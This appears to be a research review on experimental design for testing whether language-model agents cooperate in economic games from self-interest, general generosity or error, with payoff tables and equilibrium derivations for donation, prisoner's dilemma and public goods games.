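# Evaluating Cooperation and Incentive Alignment in Populations of Language Model Agents

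## Why a high cooperation rate does not show why agents cooperate

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to choose its actions. Researchers often study how such agents treat one another by having them play games from economics, in which each player's payoff depends on the others' choices as well as its own. At every turn, the experimenter's software sends the model a prompt, reads the move from its reply and calculates the payoffs. The model has no memory of earlier rounds beyond what the prompt repeats. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, for example, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave each agent the rules, a record of its own last five rounds and anonymised information about the other players, then asked it for a decision and a reason.

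Most of these experiments report a cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which agents cooperate. A high rate can be a good sign, but agents can reach the same rate for different reasons, and those reasons determine what they will do when their situation changes.

### Dilemmas, horizons and reputations

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, but all do better if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

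The donation game reduces the dilemma to one decision by one player. A donor chooses whether to pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin et al., 2026) uses c = 1 and b = 5 in its experiments, so a donation leaves the donor 1 unit poorer and the recipient 5 units richer, a combined gain of 4. If two players can donate to each other at the same time, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gains 4 units if both give and nothing if neither does. If only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the other gains 5.

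In a single donation game between strangers, a donor who cares only about its own payoff has no reason to give, but repeating the game can create one. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, the players often cooperated, and the mathematician John Nash remarked that rational play over many rounds can differ from rational play in one. How much it differs depends on the horizon, meaning how long the game lasts and what the experimenter tells the agents about its end. With a known end, the agents know which round is the last, whereas with an open end another round may always follow. Experimenters commonly create an open end by deciding at random after each round whether play continues, and the chance that it does is called the continuation probability.

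Game theorists distinguish two ways that future interactions can make helping worthwhile. Direct reciprocity is helping someone because that person may repay it later. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* gives the example of a supplier who provides reliable service to keep a valuable buyer. Indirect reciprocity is helping someone because third parties will learn of it and treat the helper accordingly, as on online marketplaces where new buyers look up a seller's ratings.

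Indirect reciprocity needs reputation, which lets strangers learn how an agent has behaved. Reputation can come from a public record or from gossip, meaning messages in which a witness tells others, truthfully or not, what an agent did. Monitoring refers to who sees an action: only the pair involved, everyone directly, or everyone through reports.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. For repeated games, theorists usually use a stricter concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no player can gain by deviating at any point in the game. This rules out cooperation that depends on threats nobody would carry out. When theorists say that self-interested players can sustain cooperation, they mean that players cooperate in at least one such equilibrium. This does not imply that actual players will reach that equilibrium.

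### Three explanations for the same number

Suppose the agents in a repeated donation game give in 90 per cent of their turns as donor. They may give because they benefit from it. This is incentive-aligned cooperation, which appears where it serves the agent's stated objective and disappears where it does not. The definition concerns behaviour across conditions, not what happens inside the model. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the horizon was indefinite than when it was finite, as theory predicts. However, the paper attributes this to a learned association with the type of game, because the model showed no sign of reasoning back from the last round.

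A second possibility is general cooperativeness, a tendency to cooperate whether or not it pays the agent. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case. Six copies of a model each held 40 units and could pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, a catastrophe might wipe out whatever they had kept. The probability of catastrophe varied between conditions, and in one it was zero, so contributing helped nobody. Four of the five models still paid in. Three of them gave close to an equal share of the target, and the fourth, Grok 4.20, gave nearly everything it had. This is over-cooperation, meaning cooperation that lowers the agent's own expected payoff. But the prompt had not said what the players should want. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash mattered, contributions at zero risk fell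 almost to nothing for two of the four models that had paid in, and sharply for a third.

The remaining explanation is error. A model may misread the payoffs, or copy its partner without noticing that this lowers its own payoff. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, checked for this with a harmony game, in which each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Three older models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, which neither self-interest nor kindness can explain. Three newer ones always cooperated. The experimenter's software can also cause errors. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, rechecked their own earlier results and found that a cap on answer length had made some models return empty replies, which the program had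 silently replaced with fixed moves. If the replacement move is "cooperate", such a program records cooperation that no model chose.

A hypothetical example shows how little we can infer from one cooperation rate. Agents A and B each take 20 turns as donor in an open-ended game with gossip, and each gives 18 times. The experimenter then switches off the gossip and changes nothing else. No agent meets the same partner twice, so without gossip, giving can no longer benefit the giver.

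| | Gifts with gossip | Gifts without gossip | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 18 of 20 (90%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 85 points |
| Agent B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 points |

The difference between A and B shows up in the contrast, meaning the difference in cooperation rate between two conditions that differ in one feature, and not in the first column. A stops giving when giving no longer benefits it, while B continues and gives away 18 units for which it can expect no return. An agent C, whose replies come back empty and whose software fills in "cooperate" nine times out of ten, would produce the same row as B. The contrast therefore separates A from the other two, but an experimenter needs a further check, such as a harmony game or reading the raw replies, to tell a generous agent from a broken one.

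Real models can differ in much the same way. de Melo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners. The models' overall cooperation rates were nearly equal, at 57, 52 and 54 per cent. But in the last round, against a partner whose script rewarded cooperation, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Defecting on a cooperator earned 7 points instead of 5, and the partner had no later round in which to retaliate. All three models cooperated far less with partners whose script exploited them, so Claude's cooperation did depend on the partner's conduct, but in that final round it did not depend on the prospect of future rounds.

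### Four conditions, one of which can support cooperation

The invented example varies only gossip. A fuller design also varies the horizon, giving four conditions. The rules, payoffs and agents stay the same in all four, and no pair meets twice, so direct reciprocity is impossible.

| | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| Known end | Self-interested agents defect | Self-interested agents defect |
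| Open end | Self-interested agents defect | Self-interested agents can sustain cooperation |

If the agents know which round is last, a donor in that round gains nothing by giving, so it keeps its unit. Every agent can foresee this, so a donor in the round before has no reason to give either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Gossip does not change this, because no later donor will reward a good reputation. If the last round is unknown but agents cannot gossip, later agents never learn what the donor did. A donor can gain by giving only if the last round is unknown and agents can gossip.

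In that last cell, cooperation is an equilibrium only if agents care enough about later payoffs. Theorists measure this with a discount factor, the weight an agent puts on a payoff one round later relative to the same payoff now. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium there, because an agent surrounded by defectors who ignore gossip gains nothing by giving. Low cooperation in the fourth cell therefore does not prove that agents have misjudged their interests, but high cooperation in any of the other three is much harder to explain by self-interest.

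Which cell an experiment belongs to depends on what the prompt told the agents. Pechon-Elkins and Chun at first wrongly judged sustained cooperation in a fifteen-round prisoner's dilemma by the standard for a game with a known end, although their prompts had never mentioned the game's length. In the corrected version, they note that conditional cooperation can be equilibrium play when players do not know when the game will end and think it is likely enough to continue.

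### The dispute over reasoning models

The distinction became contentious because of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In 2025 two groups reported that such models cooperate less than ordinary chat models. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, ran a one-round prisoner's dilemma a hundred times per model. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o cooperated 95 times and its early reasoning model o1 only 16 times. The count fell from 96 to 3 in the reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only from 100 to 96 in that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues saw reasoning models free-ride in a repeated game about funding a common project. Both groups warned that better reasoning does not improve cooperation and may reduce it.

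Zhu and colleagues replied that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives, not inherently less cooperative. In their donation game, agents running on the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1 always gave when the game had no known end and gossip was available, and never gave in the other three conditions. Agents running on GPT-4o Mini, a chat model, gave 99 per cent of the time when the game had no known end and gossip was available, and 96 per cent of the time when gossip was available but the end was known. On this account, the chat models of 2025 looked better partly because experimenters had tested them in settings where cooperating was not in an agent's interest.

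That objection is fair for the one-round results, because defection is the dominant action in a single prisoner's dilemma. o1's 16 per cent cooperation rate is roughly what an agent that follows incentives would produce, so the experiment cannot distinguish such an agent from one that defects everywhere. The objection is weaker against the other half of Li and Shirado's study, in which groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game, where players pay into a pot that the experimenter doubles and shares out equally. Groups of GPT-4o ended with 3,932 points on average and groups of o1 with 740. This evidence is also ambiguous, because Li and Shirado deliberately did not tell the agents in advance that the game would repeat, only that future interactions were uncertain.

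The two sides also gave their agents different instructions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left any goal out of the prompt, so they measured how models behave without an assigned goal. Zhu and colleagues described every agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and measured how well models act on that description. Both findings could be true of the same model if it is generous by default but acts strategically in its own interest when prompted to.

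Later work has weakened the idea that reasoning separates models that defect from models that cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models defect consistently in one-round dilemmas with reasoning on or off. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), every model tested except GPT-4o also defected consistently in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Zhu and colleagues' own figures count against the idea too, since the chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 never gave in the three conditions where giving does not raise the giver's payoff and gave 94 per cent of the time in the fourth.

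Reasoning models do not always follow incentives well either. In *SODE* (2026), they often calculated the expected payoff of a single turn and defected on that basis, even though the game was repeated. This was short-sighted and did not respond to the incentives of the whole game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that most of the open models it covered did not adjust between fixed and shuffled partners as people do, and that several persistently over-cooperated. Some models do seem to follow incentives, but the label "reasoning model" is not enough to tell whether a particular model will do so under a particular prompt.

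### What a designer stands to lose

The designer of a platform where agents from different companies trade services or share resources may have little control over the agents' goals. The designer can choose the platform's rules, but needs to know what sustains cooperation to choose them well.

Incentive-aligned cooperation lasts as long as the incentives do. It is liable to collapse when agents learn that a contract ends on a fixed date, or when reports of bad conduct stop reaching future partners. The designer can address both problems by using open-ended contracts and continuing to pass reports on to future partners.

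General cooperativeness would survive those changes, but it is vulnerable in other ways. A defector can repeatedly collect 5 units from a generous donor without giving anything back, so operators who keep the highest-earning agents will gradually remove the donors. Tewolde describes a simulation of this kind of selection, on a scale from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation. With no mechanism to support cooperation, average performance fell from 0.072 to 0.021 as selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated. When the same players met repeatedly, selection instead raised average performance from 0.587 to 0.992. A change of instructions may also end generosity, as the added sentence about cash did for most of the generous models in Huynh and colleagues' zero-risk game.

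Cooperation that comes from error can disappear when someone rewords the rules, updates the model or fixes the software, and the payoffs would not help a designer predict this.

Misjudging why agents cooperate leads to bad decisions. A designer who thinks agents are naturally generous, when they are actually responding to a reputation system, may remove the system as unnecessary and lose the cooperation. A designer who makes the opposite mistake will credit the reputation system with cooperation it did not cause, and will trust it to sustain cooperation when less generous agents arrive.

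## Choosing the game, the pairing rule and the payoffs

To distinguish agents that follow incentives from agents that cooperate regardless, an experimenter needs a game in which it is clear what a self-interested agent would do. That depends on the rules of the game, who plays whom and how the payoffs compare.

### What each game isolates

The games in common use differ in how many steps of reasoning a player needs to find the self-interested choice in a single round.

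| Game | What players choose | Steps needed | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | A donor gives or keeps | One | Paying to help, with no guess about the other's move |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Two players cooperate or defect at once | One | The same conflict, plus expectations about the partner |
| Public goods game | Each player pays some amount into a shared pot | One | Free-riding in a group |
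| Trust game | An investor entrusts money, and a responder shares the returns or keeps them | One for the responder, two for the investor | Trustworthiness and trust, in separate roles |
| Traveler's dilemma | Two sellers set prices, and the lower price wins | Several | Depth of reasoning |
| Seller-buyer market | Sellers choose quality, buyers choose what to buy | Usually as in the trust game | Conduct in a commercial setting |
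| Stag hunt | Two players hunt together or alone | None, as cooperation is already an equilibrium | Confidence in the partner |

In the donation game, the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, defection is dominant, meaning it earns a player more whatever the others do, so one comparison of payoffs is enough to find the choice that earns a player the most. The donation game is the simplest of the three because only the donor acts and doesn't need to guess what the recipient will do.

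The trust game adds a step of reasoning for one player. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues use, an investor and a responder choose at the same time. The responder earns more by keeping the returns than by sharing them, whatever the investor does (20 instead of 10, or 4 instead of 2). The investor has no such dominant choice. Investing earns it 10 instead of 6 if the responder shares, but 0 instead of 4 if the responder keeps everything, so it must work out what the responder will do before it can see that it should hold back. An investor that invests may therefore be generous or may just expect the responder to share, whereas a responder that shares is giving up part of its own payoff.

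The traveler's dilemma takes more steps of reasoning. Two sellers each pick a whole-dollar price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If they differ, the seller with the lower price earns that price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Two sellers at $5 earn $5 each, but one that drops to $4 earns $6. Once both can see that nobody will charge $5, the same argument rules out $4 and then $3, which leaves both at $2. A model that stops partway through this reasoning looks more cooperative, so a high price can reflect shallow reasoning as easily as goodwill. A game that takes only one step of reasoning is a better starting point for studying motives.

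More realistic games have a similar drawback. Zhu and colleagues also ran a transaction market, where they tracked the share of high-quality products and how often buyers chose customised ones, and an investment game in which agents could transfer any amount they held. Games like these are closer to commerce, but they have no single "cooperate" action, so the experimenter has to choose a measure of cooperation, such as the share of the returns that a responder sends back.

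The stag hunt is useful because, unlike in a social dilemma, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in a single round. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and hunting the stag gives the highest payoff as long as the partner does the same. The only obstacle is doubt about the partner, and a harmony game removes even that. If an agent defects in the prisoner's dilemma and also hunts alone here, wariness or a habit of defecting may explain its play as well as self-interest does. When Tewolde and colleagues ran a single round as a baseline, their six models averaged 3.67 points out of a possible 5, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to settle on the stag. GPT-5.2 also defected in the social dilemmas, as a self-interested player would, but its stag hunt result is a reason not to assume that self-interest is the only cause.

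### Who meets whom

Fixed partners can sustain cooperation through direct reciprocity, without a reputation system. Zhu and colleagues prevent this with software that pairs agents at random, never puts the same two together twice, and makes each donor a recipient in the next round.

Let V be what a donor expects to earn from the next round onwards, and let γ be its discount factor. Without public information, V is the same whether the donor gives or keeps, because the only other agent that saw the choice will never meet the donor again. Giving is therefore worth −c + γV and keeping is worth γV, so keeping is better by c in every round, however long the game lasts.

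This proof assumes that the other agents respond only to public information. In a small group, a donor's refusal might still affect the donor later. A recipient that got nothing may refuse its next partner, which then refuses someone else, until the chain reaches an agent that the donor has yet to meet. An experimenter can look for this effect by checking whether agents give less after a partner has refused them.

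Requiring that no pair meets twice also limits the length of the game. An agent in a group of n has only n − 1 possible partners, so some pair must meet again after n − 1 rounds. If every agent alternates between donor and recipient, as in Zhu and colleagues' game, each agent can meet only the half of the group in the opposite role, and the limit falls to n/2 rounds. Eight agents therefore cannot play an endless game in which no pair meets twice. If the prompt describes such a game, an agent that notices the contradiction may reason as if the game had a known end.

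Tewolde and colleagues compared the two kinds of pairing in the same four dilemmas. In one condition, agents kept the same partners. In the other, they changed partners every round but could see how each new partner had recently played. The table rescales the average payoffs of their six models so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 100 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Game | Played once | Same partners | Changing partners, with records |
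|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 77 | 41 |
| Public goods game | 3 | 33 | 17 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6 | 36 | 4 |
| Trust game | 9 | 89 | 67 |

Agents did worse with changing partners in every game where a player can gain by defecting, although cooperation can be an equilibrium with either fixed or changing partners. In the stag hunt, where defecting brings no such gain, the same models averaged 4.79 points out of 5 with fixed partners and 4.96 with changing ones. This is evidence against the possibility that the losses arose simply because the records confused the models.

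The choice of game matters as much as the pairing rule. Fixed partners recover about three-quarters of the possible gains from cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but only a third in the public goods game.

### Selfishness or incentives in the public goods game

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also used a public goods game to support their claim that reasoning models tend to free-ride. Seven copies of a model played fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two institutions and decided how much to contribute to that institution's pot. The software multiplied each pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among the institution's members. If all seven agents share a pot, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes, so keeping the token is the dominant strategy in a single round.

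One of the institutions also allowed sanctions, so its members could spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing one another after seeing the contributions. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took away 3. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed.

| Model | Mean contribution (of 20) | Free-riding (5 tokens or fewer) | Chose the sanctioning institution | Tokens earned per round |
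|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% | 39.8 |

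The first four models are chat models and the rest are reasoning models. Most figures are averages over five runs, but those for o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini come from one run each. In the experiment the game was based on, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

The chat models contributed more, but "free-riding" describes the o1 models better than o3-mini. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly contributed a fixed amount, around half its tokens, whatever the others did, which looks like rule-following. The reasoning models also didn't serve their own interests especially well. Contributions can only raise a group's total, and rewards only move tokens between players, so a group can average less than 40 only if punishment destroys tokens. The o1-mini and high-effort o3-mini groups both ended below 40, so they would have earned more by never contributing and never punishing.

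o1-mini's stated reasons do refer to incentives. In one round it noted that its institution had no way to enforce cooperation, and concluded that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. That sounds like an agent that might contribute under other rules. However, o1-mini had picked the institution without sanctions itself, as it did in 72 per cent of its choices. Because the agents sorted themselves, a comparison between the two institutions cannot show what sanctions do, since agents already inclined to contribute may be the ones that join the sanctioning institution.

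The chat models' generosity also depended on the setup. GPT-4o never free-rode in these runs, but it did so about 80 per cent of the time when Tewolde and colleagues gave it a single-round, three-player public goods game and told it to maximise its own points.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore showed how these groups behave under only one set of incentives, which is not enough to separate selfishness from sensitivity to incentives. Zhu and colleagues favour sensitivity to incentives, but their evidence comes from other games and mostly from other models. A matched condition that raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 8 and kept all seven agents in one pot would tell us more. Each token paid in would then return 8/7, or about 1.14 tokens, to the agent that paid it. A self-interested agent would contribute everything, so an agent that still held back would be neither self-interested nor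 generous. Assigning agents to institutions at random would also prevent them from sorting themselves.

### Changing the cost of cooperating

Experimenters can also vary the payoffs while keeping the rules the same. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) does this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and measures strategies instead of the course of particular games.

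Their prompt called the two actions L and R, avoided the usual vocabulary of the dilemma and asked for a single letter with no explanation. They put five situations to each model: the first round, and a later round after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous one (both cooperated, only the partner defected, only the model defected, both defected). They asked 50 times per situation to estimate the probability that the model would cooperate in each. From these five probabilities they could calculate how the model's strategy would perform against any opponent. The method assumes that a model's choice depends only on the previous round, which is not always true. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds to Claude Sonnet 4, it was also less likely to cooperate if its partner had defected in the earlier one.

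With standard payoffs (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 5 and 0 when one exploits the other), four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times out of 50. The models differed mainly in how they responded to defection. GPT-4o never cooperated again after any defection, whereas Llama 3.3 cooperated 13 times out of 50 after its partner had exploited it.

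Pal and colleagues then changed the payoffs to 10 each for mutual cooperation, 0 for a lone cooperator, 10 + x for a lone defector and x each for mutual defection, and raised x from 0 to 10 in steps of one. This is equivalent to a two-way donation game. Whatever the partner does, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by x and raises the partner's by 10. At x = 0 the player loses nothing by cooperating, and at x = 10 the player's loss equals the partner's gain, so cooperation doesn't increase the pair's total payoff. An agent that follows incentives should cooperate less as x rises.

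Four simple strategies describe most of the results. Forgiver cooperates unless its partner has just exploited it. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good outcome and changes it after a bad one. In this setting, Grim cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. All four normally start by cooperating.

| Model | When cooperating is cheap | When it is expensive |
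|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Forgiver | Still Forgiver up to x = 9, then tit-for-tat at x = 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim, with a wary first move |
| GPT-4o | Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim |
| GPT-5 | Forgiver | Steadily less cooperation, close to always defecting at the top |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Always cooperates at x = 0 | Still cooperates at first and after mutual cooperation, but less after mutual defection, with uneven steps |

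GPT-5 came closest to the prediction. GPT-4o became much less forgiving when the cost changed, but two copies of it would cooperate in every round under either of its strategies. An experimenter who recorded only cooperation rates between copies would therefore see no effect of cost.

Claude's lack of response is harder to defend. Suppose an opponent defects in every round against Forgiver. Forgiver cooperates, is exploited, defects once and then tries again, so the opponent alternates between earning 10 + x and x, an average of 5 + x per round. Once x passes 5, this is more than the 10 per round it would earn by cooperating. The same is true against win-stay, lose-shift. Against Grim, a defector earns 10 + x once and x from then on, which is worse than steady cooperation in a long game. Claude was therefore open to exploitation from x = 6, while GPT-4o protected itself by switching to Grim.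 This fits Pal and colleagues' finding that, with few exceptions, the models' strategies were both fully cooperative and in equilibrium only up to x = 5, while GPT-4o's met both conditions at most values of x.

The sweep's prompt mentioned only "several rounds" and didn't give the probability that the game continues after each one. Cooperation can remain an equilibrium at a high cost if the game is likely to last long enough, so theory predicts the direction of change but not the value of x at which cooperation should stop. An experimenter who states the continuation probability can predict that value and test the prediction.

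### Multiplying every payoff

Raising x increases what an agent gives up by cooperating, relative to what cooperation produces. Multiplying every payoff by the same number keeps that ratio the same and should not change a self-interested agent's choice. If cooperating is worth 12 points over the rest of a game and defecting is worth 10, then at ten times the stakes they are worth 120 and 100, and the agent still cooperates. This holds in repeated games too, provided that everything scales, including endowments and fines, and that the agent values points in proportion to their number. A risk-averse agent might act differently at higher stakes when its partner is unpredictable, though not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns more whatever the partner does.

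Scaling the payoffs should not affect an agent that cares about its partner's points either, since those grow at the same rate. But it can reveal motives that do not grow with the payoffs. An agent that values an act of kindness at a fixed 2 points will give up 1 point for it but not 10, so its cooperation should fall as the stakes rise.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) ran this test with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma whose length the agents knew. An earlier version covered GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in five languages, with payoffs at 0.1, 1 and 10 times their original size. All three models cooperated more at the two larger scales than at the smallest, although Mistral's cooperation increased only slightly. For GPT-4o, a classifier labelled about 49 per cent of games "always defect" at the lowest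 stakes and 21 per cent at the highest.

Huynh and colleagues contrasted this with an evolutionary model, in which higher stakes led almost the whole population to defect. The model follows 100 simulated players that copy one another's strategies, and the larger the gap in payoffs, the more reliably they copy the better earner. Multiplying the payoffs widens every gap. At low stakes the players copy almost at random and many strategies survive, while at high stakes the best earner takes over, which in a ten-round game is the defector. The model therefore predicts how stakes affect the strength of selection, not what a self-interested agent should do. The right benchmark for a single agent that maximises its points is that its behaviour stays the same when the payoffs are multiplied.

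The models fail that benchmark as well. In the revised version, Huynh and colleagues tested newer Claude, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models at ten payoff scales. Changing only the scale moved cooperation by up to 64 percentage points. The pooled results showed less unconditional defection at higher stakes, but individual models moved in opposite directions, and they warn that the pooled curve does not represent any one model. Most of the change came at or below the original scale, where many payoffs are fractions. Payoffs below 1 are rare in text, and models break such numbers into different pieces, so how a model processes numbers may matter more than the size of the stakes. The experiment cannot separate this from other explanations, such as differences in training.

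The wording of the payoffs may have added to the problem. The earlier version stated them as penalties: 6 each for mutual defection, 2 each for mutual cooperation, and, when only one agent defected, 0 for the defector and 10 for its partner. If a model mistook these penalties for rewards, cooperating would seem better whatever its partner did, because 10 is more than 6 and 2 is more than 0. A selfish model would therefore choose the cooperative option, and the software would record cooperation. Some results in the revised version are consistent with this. With fractional payoffs, several models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, and Grok and Qwen did so at every scale. Two of the prompt templates called the payoffs penalties but told agents to maximise rewards. That mismatch was the same at every scale, so it cannot by itself explain why behaviour changed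 with scale, but it makes the cooperation rates harder to interpret.

Stating payoffs as whole-number gains avoids both problems. An experimenter can then run the donation game three times, first with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 5, then with 10 and 50, and then with 4 and 5. If agents behave differently in the first two games, something other than the incentives is affecting them, and the experimenter should identify it before attributing any change in the third game to incentives.

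## Working out when cooperation pays

Once an experimenter has chosen the game, the pairing rule and the payoffs, they can work out the self-interested choice in each condition with a few lines of algebra. Each result also depends on assumptions about what agents know and believe about one another, which an experiment can easily break. The main example is the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, in which agents alternate between donor and recipient.

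### A known last round

In the last round, a donor gets −c for giving and 0 for keeping, whatever the other agents are like. In each earlier round, a donor that expects all later donors to keep their units faces the same comparison, so defection is best in every round. Zhu and colleagues use this reasoning, called backward induction, to prove that universal defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium when the agents know which round is last, even if everyone sees every action.

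Each step back from the last round requires another assumption. The last donor only has to understand its own payoffs. The donor before it must also believe that the last donor understands its own payoffs, and the one before that must believe that the next donor believes this. In a 36-round game, the argument for defecting in round 1 depends on a chain of 35 such beliefs.

### An open end with public records

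Now suppose that the game has no known end and that everyone sees every action. Suppose also that all donors give until somebody refuses, after which nobody ever gives again. A donor that gives pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after, and so on. With discount factor γ, this is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − …

Each pair of rounds is worth γb − c at the time it starts, and each pair starts two rounds after the previous one, so it counts γ² times as much. The total is therefore

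(γb − c)(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor that refuses gets 0 now and from then on. Giving is at least as good when γb ≥ c, or equivalently when γ ≥ c/b. In the example, c/b is 0.2. The threat is credible because a donor gains nothing by giving once nobody rewards gifts.

| Discount factor γ | Value of cooperating | Value of refusing | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5/0.99 = −0.51 | 0 | Defection |
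| 0.5 | 1.5/0.75 = 2.0 | 0 | Agents can sustain cooperation |
| 0.99 | 3.95/0.0199 = 198.5 | 0 | Agents can sustain cooperation |

If the experimenter instead ends the game at random, the continuation probability replaces γ. If agents also discount later payoffs, the product of the continuation probability and their discount factor replaces γ.

At γ = 0.1, every gift lowers the donor's expected payoff, whatever the donor believes about others. Even if the donor received a gift at every later turn as recipient and never had to give again, those gifts would be worth γb/(1 − γ²), or about 0.51, which is only about half the cost of giving now. This condition therefore tests for over-cooperation in every round, not only in the last.

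The formula assumes that every agent plays in every round, but in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment most agents sat out most rounds. There were nine agents and 36 rounds, and agents that never gave finished with four refusals each, which implies 36 donor decisions, or one per round. The returns that Zhu and colleagues report match a calculation that discounts only from one of an agent's own turns to the next. But their prompt told agents to apply the discount factor over all remaining rounds, and an agent that also discounts the rounds it sits out will discount its future reward more heavily.

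If the software draws two of the nine agents at random each round, an agent plays with probability 2/9. If agents discount by round, the weight on an agent's next turn is (2/9)γ / (1 − (7/9)γ). At γ = 0.5 this is 0.18, slightly below the 0.2 needed for cooperation, and the threshold for γ rises to about 0.53. So γ = 0.5 is high enough for cooperation if agents discount by turn, but too low if they discount by round. The predictions for 0.1 and 0.99 are the same either way. An experimenter can remove the ambiguity by having everyone play in every round or by telling agents that the discount applies to each of their own turns.

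### Why gossip gives the same threshold

With gossip, only the recipient sees what the donor did, and the recipient then reports it to everyone. If recipients tell the truth and donors treat the reports as they would public records, a refusal has the same consequences as before. The donor again compares c now with γb later, so the threshold is still c/b. The recipient will never meet this donor again, so telling the truth is consistent with its self-interest but brings it no gain.

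Zhu and colleagues reach the same threshold, but the strategy in their proof has a flaw. Under that strategy, donors give unless someone has ever reported the recipient for defecting, and recipients report exactly what the donor did. Suppose a donor with a clean record meets a known defector. The donor is supposed to refuse as punishment, but the defector then truthfully reports the refusal, and the donor loses its own good reputation. The donor would do better to give, losing 1 unit but continuing to receive gifts. Self-interested agents would not carry out the punishment, so the strategy is not a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

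Collective punishment does not solve the problem. If everyone stopped giving after any reported refusal, a recipient that was refused would want to hide the refusal, because reporting it would end the cooperation the recipient benefits from.

A better rule depends on whom the donor refused. Refusing a recipient in good standing puts the donor in bad standing, but refusing one in bad standing changes nothing. A donor in bad standing recovers by giving to someone in good standing. Refusing a recipient in good standing therefore saves the donor c but loses it at least the next gift it would receive, worth γb, so it gives when γ ≥ c/b. A donor that meets a recipient in bad standing keeps its unit without harming its standing. Recipients still have nothing to gain by lying, so the threshold is unchanged.

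This rule needs a fuller record because readers must be able to tell whether the refused recipient was in good standing at the time. Tewolde and colleagues make the same point about reputation systems generally. Records that also cover the past partners of an agent's partners can deter players who cooperate with everyone and leave the punishing to others. Every entry in the gossip log should therefore name both the donor and the recipient.

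### Fixed partners

When the same two agents meet in every round, the threshold comes from the four payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. T is the temptation payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector.

Suppose both players use Grim, so that one defection ends cooperation for good. A player that always cooperates earns R in every round, worth R/(1 − γ). A player that defects earns T once and P from then on, worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that cooperation is at least as good when

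R ≥ (1 − γ)T + γP, or γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

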